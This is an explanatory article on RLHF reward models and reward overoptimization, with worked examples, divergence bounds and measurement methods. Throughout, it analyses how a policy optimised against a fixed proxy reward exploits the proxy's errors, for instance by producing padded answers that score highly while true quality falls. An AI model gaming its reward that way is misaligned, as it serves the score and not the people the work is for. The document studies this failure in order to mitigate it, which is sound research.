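# Reward model accuracy under policy drift and its role in reward overoptimization

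## What is a reward model, and why does it end up scoring unfamiliar text?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that response. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on human judgments of their output. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. RLHF fits a reward model to a limited number of such choices, then trains the language model to produce text that scores higher.

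*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models, and ChatGPT later made the method famous. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF is now one part of post-training, which turns a network trained to continue internet text into a usable assistant. A newer part of post-training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF is used for qualities that are harder to define, like tone and style.

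A reward model's score only approximates human judgment. During prolonged training, the score often keeps rising after the responses stop improving. A common explanation is that the reward model is by then scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

### Collecting judgments and fitting the score

Much later work follows the three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which was used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a general text-continuation model, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

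The next step produces the reward model. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine model responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs in which the preferred response is known. The reward model began as a fine-tuned language model. The researchers removed the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and trained the network to output one number instead.

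To get from pairs to a score, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on how far apart their strengths are. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice:

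loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a child. Response A is short and plain, and response B is correct but full of jargon. The reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training pushes the score difference further in A's favour. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training pushes the difference much harder in B's favour. The size of the push equals the probability the model assigned to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

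Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these numbers. A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning, and researchers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that example responses written by the contractors averaged zero.

The loss is an average over the labelled pairs, so it contains no term for kinds of response that are missing from the data. The network still returns a number for such a response, but that number depends entirely on how the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on.

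### Optimising the policy

In the final step, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts without human labels (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes many small updates. No person reads the responses during this stage. The method works well enough that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

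The policy does not maximise the reward model's score alone. Each response also carries a penalty for being much likelier under the current policy π than under the starting policy π₀:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy has moved from the starting one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. If the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained policy gives the first answer 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Policies that write whole paragraphs can diverge much further, and divergences of tens or hundreds of nats occur in experiments.

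*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on. So RLHF was designed with unfamiliar text in mind from early on.

### Accuracy and calibration

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the labeller chose. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% when predicting labellers whose judgments were in the training data, and 69.6% for labellers whose judgments were not. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model with accuracy in the low seventies can predict a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller can.

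A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs of responses used to test it. The same model can score 72% on one set and quite differently on another, so it matters whose responses the test contains.

A Bradley–Terry reward model also produces a confidence for each pair of responses, since the difference between their scores translates into a probability. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated and gives the higher-scoring response a 70% probability in a set of pairs, labellers should prefer that response in about 70% of them. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.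 For example, if one bin has 600 pairs with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the only other bin has 400 pairs with 60% average confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A reward model's calibration can change without its accuracy changing. Doubling every score would leave the rankings, and hence the accuracy, unchanged, but the difference of 0.8 in the sky example would become 1.6, and the model's confidence would rise from 69% to 83%. The size of the score differences matters in reinforcement learning because it influences how strongly training favours one response over another.

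### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some more heavily than others against the same reward model, and asked human labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

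Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) began the systematic study of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much of the later literature borrows their set-up. They replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score is called the proxy reward. They then optimised policies against the proxy alone and tracked both scores throughout.

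They optimised using PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n involves no further training, but it changes the distribution of responses. That distribution's distance from the starting policy is usually taken to be log n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000.

Both methods gave curves of the same general shape. At first the proxy reward and the gold reward rise together. With more optimization, the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward flattens, peaks and then declines. This later stage is called overoptimization, and the distance between the two curves is the proxy–gold gap. Larger proxy models and more labelled pairs gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the reward models hardly beat chance.

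The KL penalty helped less than its rationale suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not improve the gold reward achieved at a given distance from the starting policy, and its effect resembled stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a strong enough penalty eliminated overoptimization against a single reward model but significantly reduced final performance.

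### Why a large model stands in for people

Researchers use a model as an artificial gold reward mainly because human judgments are expensive. Neighbouring points on a curve differ little in quality, so each point needs many judgments, and a curve needs many points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and tested its proxies on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. A model can routinely score that many responses, but a team of labellers could not feasibly judge over a million of them.

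The gold model is normally much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues say this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully. The imitation is imperfect because Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as the winner, whereas human labellers often disagree. Coste and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they flipped a quarter of the labels.

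A more serious limitation is that a gold model can't be used to detect where its own judgments differ from what people want. Labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, and the synthetic set-up omits this source of error. In the paper's 2023 version, Gao and colleagues added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A plausible reason is that similar networks make similar mistakes, so a bad response that both score highly is counted as good.

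### A changed policy and a fixed reward model

By the end of training, the policy produces a different distribution of text from the policies that wrote most of the labelled responses. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparison data came from supervised policies, with some from policies already trained with PPO. Unless developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model, it stays fixed as the policy changes, so it has to score text unlike the responses it learned from.

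Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate how this could go wrong. If longer answers are always better among the labelled responses, the reward model may learn that length is good. Optimisation then makes answers longer than any in the labelled data, to the point where extra words no longer help, but the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues expected such failures to be the main reason the gold reward starts to fall, but this was an interpretation of their curves that they did not test separately.

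This concern is now standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that good predictions on the prompt–response pairs in the training data do not guarantee good predictions on the pairs that the optimised policy generates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the difference in prediction quality between these two distributions the reward-model generalization gap. The size of the gap has to be measured in each case, and it need not be large. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key and found that the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 steps of training, even as the policy changed. The run was short, however, and the model was small.

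The claim that distribution shift makes reward models less accurate is easily confused with the weaker claim that reward models are imperfect. Stiennon and colleagues mention both in one sentence, where they say that their reward model had limited capacity and saw a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. Limited capacity and scarce data cause errors even on fresh responses from the starting policy, and a policy under optimisation can exploit those errors without producing anything unfamiliar. The narrow range is a separate problem that appears only once the policy produces text outside it.

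If the reward model's imperfection fully explains overoptimization, a model that ranks 72% of pairs correctly on the starting policy's outputs should be about as accurate on similarly difficult pairs from the trained policy, and more labels on the starting policy's outputs should reduce overoptimization. If distribution shift is the main cause, accuracy should fall as the policy moves away from its starting point, and labels on the new outputs should help considerably more than further labels on the starting policy's outputs.

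## Why would a changing policy make a fixed reward model wrong?

Write e for the reward model's error on a response y to a prompt x:

e(x, y) = proxy reward of y − gold reward of y.

A policy's proxy–gold gap is the average of e, the proxy reward minus the gold reward, over the responses it generates. The reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so e stays fixed for each response. If the prompts also stay the same, the gap can grow only when the policy's distribution over responses changes.

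The statement "distribution shift causes the gap to grow" is therefore partly true by definition. It would hold even if the errors were pure noise, equally large on familiar and unfamiliar text. In that case, a reward model trained on the new outputs would err just as much.

The substantive claim is that a reward model trained on the current policy's outputs would err much less on those outputs than the old reward model does. This could be true because the old data contain too few examples of what the policy now writes. It could also be true because the reward model cannot fit both the old and the new responses, and was trained to fit the old ones.

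### Three kinds of answer

In a simple example, a policy can give a plain, good or padded answer to a single prompt. The reward model scores plain and good answers perfectly but scores padded ones incorrectly.

| | Plain | Good | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Gold reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Error e | 0 | 0 | 5 |

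The starting policy's average gold reward is 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × (−2) = 0.097, and its average proxy reward is 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.102. The gap of 0.005 is the error of 5 multiplied by its frequency of 0.001.

Now optimise the policy for proxy reward r with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective. For any policy π, the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀ equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_β. Setting π equal to π_β makes the subtracted term zero, its smallest possible value, so π_β is the maximum. Training with PPO only approximates this policy, but the formula gives the direction of the pressure.

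At β = 1, the multipliers for plain, good and padded answers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 0.9, 0.269 and 0.020, which add up to 1.189. Dividing by that total gives 75.7% plain, 22.6% good and 1.7% padded answers. Halving β squares the multipliers to 1, 7.39 and 403. The weighted shares become 0.9, 0.732 and 0.403, which add up to 2.035, so the policy's answers are now 44.2% plain, 35.9% good and 19.8% padded.

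To find the accuracy, consider pairs of answers of different kinds. The reward model ranks good above plain, which is right, and padded above both, which is wrong. Each type of pair turns up in proportion to the product of the two shares. For the starting policy the products are 0.0891 for good and plain, 0.0009 for padded and plain, and 0.0001 for padded and good, so the accuracy is 0.0891/0.0901, or 98.9%. The same calculation at the other settings gives:

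| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answers | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy on pairs of different kinds | 98.9% | 91% | 50% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Average gold reward | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| KL divergence from the start (nats) | 0 | 0.10 | 1.20 |

The gold reward almost doubles and then drops below its starting value, while the proxy reward climbs throughout. Gao and colleagues' curves have the same shape. In this example, the whole effect comes from the reward model's mistake about one answer in a thousand.

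As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, measured on the current policy's answers. The average gold reward therefore rises while gold and proxy rewards are positively correlated on those answers, and peaks when the correlation reaches zero. In the example, the peak is at β ≈ 0.81, where the average gold reward is 0.20. At that point, only 3% of answers are padded, and the reward model still ranks 86% of mixed pairs correctly. These few padded answers cancel the correlation because their scores are so extreme.

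### How far can the average error move?

The example generalises to a bound. Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the importance weight of a response, which is how many times likelier it has become. An average over the current policy is the same as a w-weighted average over the starting policy, so the change in the gap is the starting-policy average of (w − 1) · e. Since w − 1 averages to zero under the starting policy, subtracting a constant from e changes nothing, and one may replace e by its deviation from its mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. This gives

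| gap(π) − gap(π₀) | ≤ SD₀(e) · √χ²(π‖π₀).

SD₀(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the starting policy. The chi-square divergence χ², another measure of how far the policy has moved, is the average of (w − 1)² under the starting policy. Using a standard deviation helps because it doesn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

The derivation assumes that the current policy never writes a text that had zero probability under the starting policy. This formally holds for language models, because their output layer gives every text a positive probability. The bound is also useless if either factor is infinite, and the first factor can be infinite when errors are heavy-tailed.

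In the three-kinds example, the standard deviation of the error is 0.158. At β = 1 the chi-square divergence is 0.44, so the gap can change by at most 0.105, and it changes by 0.079. At β = 0.5 the divergence is 39.8, the limit is 0.997, and the gap changes by 0.986. This second change is close to its limit because nearly all of the divergence comes from padded answers, which are also the source of the error. A policy could move just as far in a harmless direction without changing the gap. The inequality allows a large gap, but the policy moves towards one because it is optimised against the proxy.

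Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the same inequality into a guarantee about gold reward. They assume that proxy and gold have a positive correlation ρ on the starting policy's outputs, and that the new policy stays within the starting policy's range of possible outputs. With each reward's improvement measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, their theorem reads

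gold improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy improvement − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

The padded-answer reward model has a correlation of 0.87 with the gold reward at the start. At β = 1, the theorem guarantees that the average gold reward rises by at least 0.08 in the original units, and it rises by 0.10. At β = 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the average gold reward falls by no more than 0.137, and it falls by 0.134.

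The formula also affects the choice of training penalty. By the end of the example, a padded answer is 198 times as likely as it was at the start. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 5.3, while the chi-square divergence uses the ratio itself. A policy can therefore make a rare response common with only a modest increase in KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in an RLHF experiment with a large reward model as the gold standard. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-square penalty 16.94. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27, so the experiment is much clearer evidence for using a penalty than for switching from KL to chi-square.

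For heavily trained policies, the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Because 1 + χ² is always at least exp(KL), a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its starting point has a chi-square divergence above 22,000. The bound multiplies the standard deviation of the error by the square root of this divergence, about 148. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when that standard deviation is below about 0.007. The multiplier is smaller for best-of-n sampling, because no response can become more than n times as likely. In that case 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), which is about 500 for the best of 1,000 and gives a multiplier of about 22.

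### Why a low average error protects so little

Training a reward model reduces its average error over the labelled responses. If the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs is s, a kind of response with probability p can have an error as large as s/√p. With s = 0.158, the error can reach 0.5 on a kind that makes up one response in ten, 5 on one in a thousand and 158 on one in a million. Optimisation can then make the rare kind hundreds of times more common, as it did with the padded answers.

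An ordinary test set would probably not reveal the problem. If labellers choose between answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the gold rewards, they will sometimes prefer a plain answer to a good one. On mixed pairs from the starting policy, the faulty reward model would then agree with their choices 72.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a perfect reward model. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of each figure is about one percentage point, so the two models would be hard to tell apart.

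The example also shows how fresh labels could help. If annotators compare random pairs of the starting policy's answers, only 0.2% of comparisons pair a padded answer with another kind, or about 20 in a data set of 10,000. With pairs from the policy at β = 0.5, the share is 32%, or about 3,200. A flexible reward model might learn from 20 such comparisons that padding is bad, but a data set of 500 pairs from the starting policy would contain only about one.

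Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute overoptimization to distribution shift combined with uncertainty about responses that the data cover badly. They assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, so scarce data are the only source of error. They design an algorithm that penalises suspiciously high rewards, and prove that it does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover. The maximum shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient.

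An example in the same paper uses three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The example uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, regardless of how the rest is divided between a and c. One such policy produces a and c half the time each, so its average true reward is 0.5, down from 0.675 under the starting policy, even though it fits the only comparison in the data.

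The same reversal has turned up in experiments outside language modelling. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a reward model trained on partly mislabelled preferences with one trained on correct labels. The model trained with the labelling errors was closer to the true reward than the other model on the data used for reward learning, but further away on the data that arose during policy optimisation. So the ranking of two reward models can depend on whose behaviour they are tested on.

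### When the reward model cannot fit everything

Enough labels from the starting policy would fix errors caused by scarce data, because they would cover more of the rare responses. A harder problem arises when the reward model that best fits the starting policy's outputs differs from the one that best fits the current policy's outputs, however many labels one collects.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs without a change in the rule linking inputs to labels. In RLHF the responses change, while people's preferences between any two given responses presumably stay the same. The consequences depend on whether the reward model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule exactly. If so, that setting is the best fit for both old and new inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that,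 for a large class of such problems, ordinary training on the old data is optimal up to a constant factor, even when the goal is to predict on the new inputs. The shift can still increase the error. The error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, but the constant of proportionality is large when predictions on the new inputs depend on parameters about which the old data hold little information, such as a separate parameter for the score of padded answers.

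If the reward model is misspecified, no parameter setting is right for every pair of answers, and training gives more weight to errors on pairs that appear more often. Suppose that, in the earlier example, good answers are 100 words longer than plain ones, padded answers are 300 words longer than plain ones, and the reward model can only award a fixed number of points per 100 extra words. Awarding one point reproduces the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels on pairs from the starting policy, the best-fitting value is close to that, at +0.87. With unlimited labels on pairs from the policy at β = 0.5, it is −0.46. The reward model switches from favouring long answers to penalising them, even though the preferences are identical in both cases.

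Retraining this reward model has a limited benefit. On mixed pairs from the current policy, the average loss falls from 1.35 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for random guessing, but accuracy stays at 50%. The old model wrongly ranked padded answers above the others, and the new one wrongly ranks plain answers above good ones. Optimising the starting policy against the new model at β = 0.5 would give an average gold reward of about 0.04. This is higher than the −0.04 obtained with the original proxy but lower than the starting policy's 0.10 before any optimisation. Labels from the current distribution fit the reward model to the relevant answers, but they can't correct errors that arise because the model is too crude.

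Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain overoptimization mainly by misspecification. They assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward. As the data set grows, standard training converges to the best approximation on the starting policy's response pairs. But each later policy update requires the best approximation on the current policy's pairs, and the two are typically the same only at the first step. The standard procedure may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. They conclude that one should refit the reward model as the policy changes, which they do by reweighting the old labels.

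Their argument shows that the old fit is no better than the new one on the current policy's outputs, but not how much worse it is. That depends on how badly misspecified real reward models are. These are large networks that can represent far more than a preference for length, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that over-parameterised models can be misspecified too. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies suffer less overoptimization, which fits the idea that limited capacity matters, though larger networks may simply learn more from the same labels.

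Direct training on preferences has the same weakness. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO in effect fits a reward function that the policy can represent, and weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. When the policy cannot represent the true reward, changing those frequencies changes the fitted reward, and the resulting policy can reverse some preferences or have a lower average reward than the starting policy.

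How the data were collected can make a restricted reward model wrong even about common responses. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally frequent prompts and two responses, A and B, rated from 0 to 1. A is better than B by 1/8 on both prompts, and both responses get a bonus of 3/4 on the first prompt, perhaps because it is easy. The reward model learns from individual ratings and must give each response the same score on both prompts. The policy that collected the data wrote A a quarter of the time on the easy prompt and three quarters of the time on the hard one. A's average rating is then 5/16 and B's is 9/16, so the best-fitting reward model scores B above A on both prompts. Data from a policy that wrote both responses equally often on each prompt would have led to the right ranking.

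RLHF avoids this problem because its labellers compare two responses to the same prompt, and the bonus cancels. Lee and colleagues confirm that a model trained on differences within a prompt picks the better response, with an error probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of prompts grows. Comparisons don't remove errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, such as the error on padded answers.

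Could a cleverer learning method avoid the amplification of rare errors? Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits what any method can do. Let ε be the smallest average squared error that any available reward model achieves on the data distribution, and let C measure coverage, so that in their construction the rarer of two responses has probability 1/C. A learner has N numerical ratings and a finite list of F candidate reward models, with rewards between 0 and R. For every learner there is some true reward under which its policy falls short of the best policy, on average, by at least

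(1/48) · ( √(C·ε) + R · √( C · log₂F / N ) ).

The theorem requires C to be at least 2, ε to be at most R²/(32C), and N to be at least C · log₂F. Misspecification produces the term √(C·ε). Like the chi-square bound, this term is a root-mean-square error multiplied by the square root of a coverage factor. The other term comes from limited data and shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

This is a worst-case result with small constants, and it does not show that a typical reward model behaves this badly. The construction also spreads the unlearnable errors over more prompts as N grows, so the result does not cover one fixed problem with infinite data. A bound on the error for every response would remove the amplification, because reweighting cannot push an average above its largest term, but training on labelled pairs does not guarantee such a bound.

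### Separating new prompts from new responses

So far the prompts have stayed fixed. In practice a developer may collect labels on one set of prompts and train or deploy the policy on another. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that covers both changes. They put the gold and proxy rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and write L for the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data. Their result for reward error is

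| gap(π) | ≤ 𝒞 · √L, with 𝒞 = √(1 + χ²),

where χ² now compares the current prompt–response pairs with those in the training data. This is the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument without the subtraction of the mean, so it limits the gap itself and not just its change. They then show that

𝒞 ≤ 𝒞(prompt) · 𝒞(policy).

For each prompt, the frequency ratio is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the labelled data. The prompt factor is the root mean square of this ratio over the labelled prompts. The policy factor applies the same calculation to the responses to each prompt and takes the largest result across prompts.

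If 95% of the labelled prompts are general questions and 5% are about programming, and the policy then faces an even mixture, the prompt factor is √(0.5²/0.95 + 0.5²/0.05), or about 2.3. In the three-kinds example, the policy at β = 0.5 has a policy factor of 6.4. If that policy changed in the same way on every prompt, the two factors would multiply to about 14.7. The padded-answer reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.158 on a scale from −2 to 3, which is 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound on the gap is then 0.20 of the full scale with the old prompts and 0.46 with the new ones.

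The bound multiplies the factors for the two kinds of shift, but their actual effects may not compound, because the reward model might be quite accurate on programming questions despite having few of them in its data. The policy factor is also pessimistic, because a drastic change in the policy on one prompt determines the factor for all prompts.

Tang and colleagues use this result as the reward-shift term in a bound on the difference between the training objective measured on a sample and its true value under the gold reward. The bound has two other terms. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer evaluates more prompts and more responses per prompt. The other arises because developers often clip extreme values of the log-probability ratio when they estimate the KL penalty. Neither collecting more samples nor removing the clipping reduces the reward-shift term.

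The assumptions are mild in theory. The current policy and prompts must stay within the range of the training data, the chi-square divergence and the mean squared error must be finite, and the log-probability ratio must have a finite average. The basic theorem also assumes that the policy is chosen before the evaluation sample. A companion version drops that condition but has a larger sampling term. In practice, preference labels alone are not enough to compute L, because labellers report which response they prefer and never the gold reward. The bound identifies two uses for a labelling budget, improving the fit where data already exist and collecting data closer to the policy's current outputs, but it gives no rule for dividing the budget between them.

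## What does accuracy on the policy's own outputs measure, and what does it miss?

The bounds above limit how much damage a reward model's errors could do. To measure the actual damage in a particular run, researchers have to test the reward model on text the policy generated in that run. The usual measure is on-policy accuracy, the share of response pairs sampled from the current policy that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold reward. This accuracy can fall even if the reward model has not become worse, and it can hold steady while the gap between proxy and gold reward grows.

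### Taking the measurement

The researcher saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, before the first update and at intervals during training. Each checkpoint generates at least two responses to every prompt in a shared set, using the sampling settings from training. Annotators, an answer key or a stronger model then supply the gold labels, and the original reward model scores every response. Human annotators should see the responses from all checkpoints shuffled together, with the source checkpoint hidden, because their standards may drift over a long project.

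Researchers can use these data to compute accuracy, calibration and average error at each checkpoint. The average error is the proxy–gold gap, and measuring it requires more than a record of which response won. If the gold standard is a model, researchers can rescale both sets of scores to have the same mean and spread on the starting policy's outputs. If it is a panel of people, they can ask the panel to compare new responses with the starting policy's responses, then compare the actual win rate with the one implied by the reward model's scores.

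The procedure takes almost no extra effort when there is an answer key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the automatic check ran alongside training without affecting the reward. But an answer key can't rank two right answers or two wrong ones. In that study, 57% of the groups of eight answers to a prompt were all right or all wrong, so they contained no pair to rank. The paper also warns against relying on expected calibration error. A judge that gives every answer the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct answers, has an error of zero but is useless for choosing between answers.

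How many pairs does each checkpoint need? To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with independent pairs, the standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 72% to 66%, the formula gives about 930 pairs per checkpoint. Detecting a fall half that size, to 69%, requires about 3,600.

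These figures are minimums. Several pairs from the same prompt carry less information than the same number from separate prompts. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the requirement rises from 930 pairs to nearly 1,800. Noisy labels increase it more. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, as in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments, true accuracies of 72% and 66% are measured as 61% and 58%, and detecting the difference takes about 4,200 pairs. A study that labels a few hundred pairs per checkpoint can therefore miss an important decline.

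### What a benchmark leaves out

Most published reward model accuracies come from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses with known rankings. A reward model that isn't updated gets the same score on such a benchmark throughout a training run, so the score can't show a decline in accuracy on the policy's outputs. The benchmark's responses also come from models other than the policy, and often answer prompts that aren't used in the run.

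In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a score predicts. Most of their 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-16 moves the distribution of responses by less than 2 nats, so the reward model mostly judges ordinary outputs of an unchanged policy.

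The same benchmark was a much weaker predictor of results with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy against 17 of the reward models. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave the policy little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's recipe within their own training set-up rather than simply download the model.

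*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement of a response. The two performed comparably on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a policy under the same set-up, the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general, scientific, coding and instruction-following ability while the other's performance collapsed. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can therefore lead to very different training results, though a single pair can't show how common this is.

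### Harder pairs

Measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs tests the reward model on the relevant text, but the result also depends on how hard the pairs are to rank. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt tend to become more alike, and it stops writing the obviously bad answers that made many of the early pairs easy. The pairs become harder to rank, so accuracy falls even if the reward model's errors are no larger than before.

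A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the true difference in gold reward between two responses is normally distributed around zero, and that the difference in their proxy scores equals the true difference plus an independent normal error. Let s be the standard deviation of the true differences divided by that of the errors. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s)/π.

We can derive this by dividing the true difference and the error by their standard deviations and plotting them as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. When the first response is truly better, the point lies in the right half-plane. The reward model ranks the pair correctly unless a negative error outweighs the true difference, so the correct region runs from straight up to an angle of arctan(s) below the horizontal. This region covers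 π/2 + arctan(s) of the half-plane's total angle of π, and the fraction is the same in the left half-plane.

If the true differences and the errors have equal spread, s is 1 and the accuracy is 75%. Halving the spread of the true differences lowers accuracy to 65%, and so does doubling the spread of the errors. A fall from 72% to 66% could mean that the spread of the true differences has shrunk by a third or that the spread of the errors has grown by half, and you can't tell which from accuracy alone. The errors may also shrink as responses become more alike, since a reward model probably makes similar mistakes about similar texts. If both spreads shrink in proportion, accuracy stays the same.

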